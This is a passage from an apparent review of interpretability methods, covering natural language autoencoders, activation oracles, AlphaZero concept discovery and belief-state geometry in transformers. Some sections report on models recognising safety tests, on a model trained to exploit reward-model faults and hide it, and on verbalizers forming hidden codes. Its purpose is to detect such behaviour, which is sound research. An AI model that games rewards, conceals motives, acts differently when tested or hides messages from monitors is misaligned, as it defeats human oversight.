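The verbalizer could have recovered the country's name from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. To test whether this was feasible, researchers trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions using the reconstructed text. This method matched or beat the LatentQA verbalizer on four of the six types of question.

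When the verbalizer was given facts that the target lacked, it often used those facts in its answers, even though the target's activations couldn't have contained them. To find out what information the target has, researchers therefore need to ask questions on which the two models have different information.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs no questions or answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor receives only the text, so it can recover the activation only if the text carries information about it. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

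The verbalizer is a full copy of the target and writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer under study, with one added linear step that produces the reconstruction. The loss is the average squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is the verbalizer's description of h, and R is the reconstructor. All activations are first scaled to length one. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues measure the reconstruction by its explained variance, as researchers do for sparse autoencoders.

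Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense:

1. Cut ordinary texts off at random points, and save the target's activation at the last token.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read each text and list the four or five features that a language model would be using to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the list.

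The warm start gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, since the error can't be traced back through a choice of words in the way it can through ordinary arithmetic:

1. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into an activation, and the description's reward is minus the squared error.
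3. Training makes descriptions that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely.
4. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the new descriptions.

If four descriptions of one activation have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start. Explained variance rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs studied on three Claude models.

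Nobody labels concepts, but the method still has a structural hypothesis, which is that a short English text can hold most of what matters in an activation. The warm start adds Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model attends to, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of its lists, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasted through the rest of training. Without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as explained variance rose.

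### From Russian answers to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian to a prompt that contained the word "vodka", but the word does not seem to have been the trigger. The descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

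They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted mentions of languages in the descriptions. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the answer began, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat the user as a foreigner writing in English, on very little evidence.

This suggested that the behavior might have come from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on them would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

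The search confirmed the guess without relying on the descriptions, so the guess would stand even if many of their details were false. Finding the examples is still weaker evidence than removing them and seeing the behaviour stop. The case also shows an advantage over oracles, since nobody would have known to ask one about the user's native language.

### Editing a description to change the output

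An NLA can also produce interventions. Researchers edit a description, reconstruct an activation from both versions, and take the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then scale Δ to a chosen strength and add it to the real activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, whose rhyme a smaller Claude model had planned. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, and added the resulting Δ at that one token.

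With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller model, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

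Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference vector to the activations at one token of the system prompt. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector of the same kind, even though the edit mentioned no particular number. But the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

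I think both experiments are better evidence that the reconstructor works than that the descriptions are accurate. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the output in a related way. But the edits didn't involve most of the original description, so the experiments don't show that all of it was true of the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to recreate the activation, but not that the text describes what the activation does.

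### How much of a description is false?

Descriptions often contain confabulations, fluent claims that are false. On the rhyming prompt, one of them quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims about the input and check each against the text. They found three patterns:

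- Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, a description correctly gave the topic but also named a source that the text didn't mention.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once.
- Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but with too much noise to judge any single claim.

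They therefore recommend reading for themes and repetition and distrusting single details. These rules come from claims about the input, which a reader can check. Applying them to claims about the target's reasoning is an extrapolation. Repetition is a limited safeguard there because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the verbalizer could make the same wrong guess from each.

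The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during their training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and found that it rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model checked the claims against the source text. Another saw only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The table gives the results in per cent:

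| Target | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 99.0 |

The descriptions are therefore informative but unreliable. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about a real name, but it gave three wrong names. The first column probably overstates how many claims are false, because "unsupported" also covers claims that are true of the activation but absent from the text, such as a correct account of what the target was about to write.

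### Why training leaves false claims in place

The reward depends on the reconstruction as a whole, so a false claim isn't penalized if the reconstructor ignores it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is higher, because the test is insensitive. In a control with a topic the activation was known to encode, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it relies on the general subject.

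In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a description from an alternative. It identified the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was a copy with one claim made false, it identified the original 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is only one and a half standard errors above chance. However, Denamganaï treated the original descriptions as true, and we would expect a low score if their claims were often false already.

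A description can also add true information without increasing the reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose a description correctly narrows them down to the first two. The mean is still (0, 0). If the reconstruction must have length one, its expected squared error is 2 − 2 × (its dot product with the mean), which is 2 in both cases, so ruling out half the possibilities doesn't increase the reward.

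One alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" is enough to identify the activation as (1, 0). On three models, this method kept most of the gain in useful information, while false claims grew more slowly.

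Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead added a reward from a language model that checks claims against the text. Using this reward for the last 50 training steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. A check against the text also can't correct a false claim about the target's reasoning.

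### Testing for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people can't read, such as one that stores information in the number of commas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes keep the meaning but should destroy a code based on wording or order. Explained variance fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions, and the reconstructions moved by only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's description.

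A code can survive a paraphrase if it consists of false statements. In Dingeto's experiments on small networks and artificial stories, the verbalizer and reconstructor could come to use a wrong word to stand for a certain state of the activation. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. A faithful paraphrase would keep the wrong word's meaning, and so presumably the code, which means that a paraphrase test on a large model rules out only some kinds of code. Dingeto exposed these codes with a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

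### Testing for a belief that nobody can observe

Developers want to know whether a model represents a safety test as a test, because a model that does might behave differently in real use. Sometimes the model's output mentions that it may be in a test. When it doesn't, there is no record to check a description of the activations against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken this representation and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

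For each conversation with Opus 4.6, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the response. They counted the conversation as "aware" if a language model judged that any of the 50 referred to an evaluation. They then made three comparisons:

1. **Tests against real use.** The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never expressed any suspicion in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.
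2. **Steering.** They added a vector for being tested to the activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
3. **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote a chemistry exam question, for instance, as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Across 11 evaluations, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within noise.

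The first and third comparisons change the text as well as the supposed belief, so a verbalizer that only recognised exam questions would give the same results. Steering is a better test of whether the descriptions depend on the activations. It shows that the verbalizer can detect a vector that researchers have added, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model contained one. The researchers built the vector by contrasting a prompt that announced a test with a matched control, and Noël found that vectors built this way can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts.

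Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, and the rule that one token out of 50 is enough to count is arbitrary. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own output. Even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

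### What the descriptions add to the text

An NLA's verbalizer never sees the input, but much of the input can be recovered from the activation, so the objection by Li and colleagues applies here too. Bazzani and Mossing addressed it by testing for information that the target model can't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each request, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text.

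This is good evidence that the descriptions bring out information that the target has but doesn't use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, though, so the descriptions aren't the only way to get this information. As training continued, scores for the period of a book and for intermediate steps in maths problems peaked early and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving.

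Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known faults in the model that scores chatbot answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An automated auditor had to find the reason for Haiku's odd behaviour without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

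The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained the motive. It could have described the motive from those weights alone. But descriptions from NLAs for a later layer didn't include the scoring model, and earlier work had also failed to find the relevant features that late in the network. If those NLAs started from the same weights, the difference must come partly from the activations.

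The least favourable result comes from a group that includes makers of both activation oracles and NLAs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave a second model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

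Access to an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve these predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that affected the behaviour. A list of what an activation contains can suggest a cause, as it did in the Russian case, but someone still has to test it with an intervention.

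### Looking up similar activations instead

If an oracle mostly repeats patterns from its training examples, a search through stored examples might do as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built such a system, called HARP. They stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each with the text around it. A language model with no access to the original input then works on a new activation as follows:

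1. It retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads their texts.
2. It proposes a theme that the texts share and averages the matching activations to get a direction for it.
3. It subtracts this direction from the activation and searches again with what remains.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), where the first number stands for music and the second for law. The first search returns texts about music because the music component is larger. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 1), so the second search returns texts about law.

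| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Finding a secret word that the model hints at | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding which gender the model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also covered more of the main themes when describing whole passages without being told what to look for. The oracle was better at identifying secret words, but HARP came close with a single search. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that oracles and sparse autoencoders resemble compressed databases of their training data. They didn't compare HARP with NLAs.

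Usefully, a reader can inspect the retrieved texts and test the directions. Gaps are also easier to repair. HARP did badly on summaries of American laws until some legal documents were added to its database, which took no training. However, HARP can find only themes that its stored texts contain and that it can isolate by adding, averaging and subtracting activations.

### Which representations can a model put into words?

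All these methods could miss information that a model uses but can't express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) studies the boundary between what a model can and can't express. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

For one layer, they measure how a small change in each number of the activation changes each number in the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives a table J. The reading of an activation h is then:

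lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, and W is the set of weights the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for words. Averaging over many prompts separates words the activation generally makes the model more likely to say from words it leads to only in one context.

J is needed because layers can represent the same concept differently. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and the last layer represents it as (0, 1). The logit lens, an older method, applies W directly to (1, 0) and gives some other word. If J = [0 1; 1 0], then J times (1, 0) is (0, 1), and applying W to that gives "spider".

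When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that these word-like representations make up only a small part of what the model represents. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate thought.

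If that is right, even an honest account by a model of itself leaves out most of its processing. A trained verbalizer may not have this limit, because its reward depends on reconstructing the whole activation. The results on bloggers' ages and native languages suggest that it doesn't, although nobody has shown that this information lies outside the part of the activation that the lens can read. The lens covers only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

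## Handling concepts that have no human name

A verbalizer can describe an activation only in words that already exist. That's enough for a familiar concept that nobody thought to test for, such as the archaic spellings that separated two OLMo2 models, but it may not be enough for a concept that people have no word for. Such concepts seem most likely in a system that outperforms people at something it didn't learn from them, which is why the main studies are about chess.

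AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A search procedure uses the network to try out sequences of moves before choosing a move.

### Testing AlphaZero for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) started with concepts that chess players already use. They wrote programs for 116 of them, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and added the parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate a position. They then used positions from human games to train linear probes for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

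For many of the concepts, probe scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly from layer to layer and levelled off by about the tenth of 20 layers. The remaining layers must be computing the move or something that wasn't on the list.

The probes for Stockfish's threat score improved at first during AlphaZero's training, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. The longer first version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), gives two possible reasons for a poor fit on threats: AlphaZero may value threats differently, or it may encode them in a form that the probes miss. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar decline across the layers of another chess network. Accuracy on human concepts falls from up to 85%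 in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones, whose representations they call "alien". But a network that discards details of the board once it has used them to choose a move would show the same decline.

Sometimes a mismatch has an ordinary explanation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The activations apparently reflected the capture, while Stockfish's formula scores only the current position.

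### Factors without names

In the 2021 version, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for concepts that weren't on the list. This method approximates each activation as a sum of a few shared patterns, called factors, with strengths that can't be negative. They found factors related to the choice of move, and saw the set of possible moves build up over several layers. They called these findings preliminary.

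A factor is only a list of numbers, so someone has to look at the boards on which it is strong and recognise what they have in common. A chess player can do this for a factor that tracks where the pieces can move, but may see no pattern if the concept is new.

Like the red square that a sparse autoencoder could rebuild in two ways, a set of activations can have more than one exact factorisation. Here are two for the same three made-up activations:

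| Activation | Using (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Using (1, 2) and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ⅓ and ⅓ |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

If neither pair matches a familiar concept, the researcher has no basis for choosing between them.

### From a search tree to a concept vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, replaced the name with a practical requirement. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which someone else can learn and then use on a new task. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's plans:

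1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other (enough to score about 61% against it). Keep the positions on which they disagree about the best move, since these probably require something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several lines that it rated worse. Ignore pairs with similar ratings.
3. Find a vector v whose dot product with the activations is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, at every step. If several vectors qualify, take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.
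4. Search for other positions in which the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. These are the concept's prototypes.

For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the comparison in step 3.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and compare the two lines after one move and after two:

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
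|---|---|---|---|
| One | (3, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Two | (4, 1, 5) | (3, 2, 5) | (1, −1, 0) |

A vector of zeros would give both lines the same score, so we require a difference of at least 1. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives differences of 2 and 1, with a total size of 1. The vector (1, 0, 1) gives the same differences but has a total size of 2, so the method selects (1, 0, 0).

Like probing, this method assumes that concepts are directions. It also uses one vector to account for a whole plan, although a plan may involve several concepts, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

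### Which vectors are worth teaching?

One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers per position. In a space that large, some vectors fit only a single position, and others represent concepts that players already know. The researchers used two filters to remove both kinds.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. It trains on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, and the researchers then measure how often the two agree on the other prototypes. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

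A control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students taught with prototypes improved more than the control group, both on new prototypes of the same concept and on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be better training material in general, and only part of the improvement seems specific to the concept.

The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then reconstructed each concept vector twice, using the same number of directions from each set. For example, if the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's, the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 with the human direction and 0.6² = 0.36 with AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the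 difference, 0.28. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts.

The novelty score compares games, so it doesn't measure what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in games, for example because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The grandmasters' failure to find the moves is better evidence of novelty.

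### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any of the concepts.

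The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but the standard error looks too small. It must be at least 0.32 if the changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. The gain would still be well above zero with a standard error of 0.32, but that calculation assumes the 13 concepts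 are independent, and they come from only four people.

All four players went through the same phases, and the paper describes no control group. Each player studied different concepts, so no concept was tested on two people. The gain could therefore come from easier puzzles in the last phase, although the researchers assigned puzzles to phases at random. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions could also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise the possibility of priming, but they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

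One concept from AlphaZero shows how hard these concepts are to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice near its own king. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

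Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit it's unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common or why AlphaZero would treat them as one concept. They also use a graph to link the vector to known concepts, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links only relate the concept to familiar ones and don't define it.

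### Coining new words

Showing examples works in chess because players already learn from puzzles. In other fields, people may need a way to refer to the concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for creating new words. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem. The new words would name either human concepts we want machines to learn or machine concepts we need to learn. A good word is general enough to use in other contexts but specific enough to be informative.

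Researchers can give a language model a new word by adding an entry to the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. They train only this entry, using examples of the behaviour the word should produce, and can then use the word in ordinary prompts. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes them more varied. These examples show that the mechanism works, but neither names a machine concept, because people already have words for length and variety.

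*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a way to find out what a new word means to the model. The researchers asked the model questions such as what kinds of response the word describes, or had it plan an answer that fits the word. Some questions produced nothing useful for some words, so they gave all the replies to another model, Gemini, to summarise. They had trained one word to produce wrong answers, starting from the embedding for "single", and the model's definition of it mentioned giving incorrect answers.

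These definitions are easier to check than a verbalizer's descriptions of activations, because anyone can put the new word into a prompt. A researcher can replace the word with its definition and see whether the model's answers stay the same. If they change, the definition is incomplete or wrong. The example with wrong answers is reassuring because the researchers knew what the word should mean, but for a concept with no human name, even a correct definition might be long, vague or misleadingly close to a familiar idea.

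### Did the learner get the same concept?

Any set of examples fits more than one concept. A grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's solutions might learn the intended plan, or just a rule such as "consider quiet moves that look slightly wrong". This rule could help on many of the new puzzles, because the researchers chose positions that were hard even for a slightly weaker AlphaZero. Similarly, a new word trained on short answers could mean "brief", or it could mean "careless" if those answers were also less careful.

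New examples chosen in the same way can't rule this out, because both interpretations may fit them equally well. A better experiment would teach one group of players concept A and another group concept B, then test both groups on both. Suppose the average gains, in puzzles, were:

| Taught | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 3 | 1 |
| Concept B | 1 | 3 |

Groups gained 1 even on the concept they didn't study, so that part of the gain could come from practice or priming. The remaining gain of 2 is specific to the concept they studied. If players had learned only a general rule, all four gains would be about the same.

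This would show that the players had learned something specific to A, but not that it was A itself. To show that, the test needs positions where A and its closest rival lead to different moves. In the bishop puzzle, a researcher could change the position so that the pawn on h6 no longer weakens the king, and check that AlphaZero now plays e3. Someone who had learned to provoke a useful weakness should also switch to e3, while someone who had only learned that the odd-looking move tends to be right would still play g5.

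A researcher can use a concept's vector, v, to build matched pairs of positions without naming the concept. The best moves in each pair are equally surprising, but v separates the chosen line from the rejected ones in only one of the two positions. If players improve just as much on the positions where v doesn't separate them, they have learned something broader than v. Researchers still have to think of the rival explanations to test. They therefore need hypotheses about what the learner might have understood instead, rather than about the network's representation.

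## Deriving the expected structure from the training data

When the data is simple enough, researchers can work out exactly what an ideal system would have to track, though chess is too complex for this. The calculation gives them a numerical hypothesis in place of a guess about concepts. If a network learns to predict the next token, they work out what a perfect predictor would have to track, calculate it for every input, and check whether the activations contain those numbers.

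### Beliefs about a hidden process

Suppose a process is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. At each step it emits a token, then either stays in the same state or switches. This is a simple hidden Markov model (HMM), in which the next state depends only on the current one. An ideal observer knows all the probabilities of the process but sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states.

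Say that the observer starts with 0.5 for each state, and then sees a token that has a probability of 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B. The update takes two steps:

1. Multiply each belief by the probability of the token in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Dividing by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.
2. Allow for a switch. If the process stays in the same state with probability 0.8, the new belief in A is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

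If the same token comes again, the belief in A rises to 0.71. If the other token comes instead, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, it falls to 0.33. Both steps fit into one formula:

new belief = bT / (sum of the entries of bT)

Here b is the row of current beliefs, and T is a table for the observed token. Each entry of T is the probability of emitting that token and moving from one state to another. In the example, the rows of T are (0.72, 0.18) and (0.06, 0.24), so bT is (0.39, 0.21), and dividing by 0.60 gives (0.65, 0.35) again.

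With two hidden states, every possible belief is a point on a line. With three, it's a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The observer can reach only some of these points by reading tokens, and those points often form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

A belief state contains more than the probabilities of the next token. For example, suppose a process emits 0, then 1, then either digit at random, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can tell that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A recurrent network carries information forward only in its activation, so it has to distinguish these two cases there to predict later digits perfectly. A transformer, the type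 of network behind most language models, can look back at earlier tokens, so it's less obvious that it must represent the belief state.

### The predicted pattern in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations. The training data came from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, one associated with each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

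They calculated the belief state for every possible input of up to ten tokens and used linear regression to predict it from the final layer's activations. This is a linear probe, but its labels came from the formula instead of from annotators. The predictions reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. Three controls support the result:

- The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture alone doesn't explain it.
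- A regression fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. Projecting 64 numbers onto a plane therefore doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

Experiments with Mess3 can't show that the network represents anything beyond the next token, because the process's belief states and next-token probabilities can each be calculated from the other with weighted sums. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which have the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

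This second pattern appeared only when the researchers concatenated the activations from all layers, which also gave the regression more inputs to fit with. The theory didn't guarantee that a linear probe would work either, since someone had built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

The 2024 experiments also didn't test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that attention heads perform a partial version of the update. The update formula processes tokens one after another, while attention processes them in parallel. The researchers built the restriction to parallel processing into the equations and could then predict the geometry of the activations and the heads' attention patterns.

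### Several hidden processes at once

Belief states quickly become too large to represent in full. If five independent processes have three states each, they have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and representing a belief over those states takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. A network could instead represent its beliefs about each process separately, with two numbers per process, or ten in total. This loses no information if the processes are independent, because the joint probabilities can be recovered by multiplying the separate ones. For example, if the first process is in state A with probability 0.65 and the second is in state C with probability 0.2, the probability of both is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13.

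Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this by combining the outputs of five such processes into single tokens. Nothing in the tokens marked which part came from which process. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The beliefs about each process lay in their own subspace, at right angles to the others. Early in training, the network kept these beliefs separate even when the processes were not quite independent and separating them made its predictions worse.

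*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two agents that respond to each other's outputs and reports that transformers form separate linear representations of each agent's beliefs.

### Processes that a language model meets in its prompt

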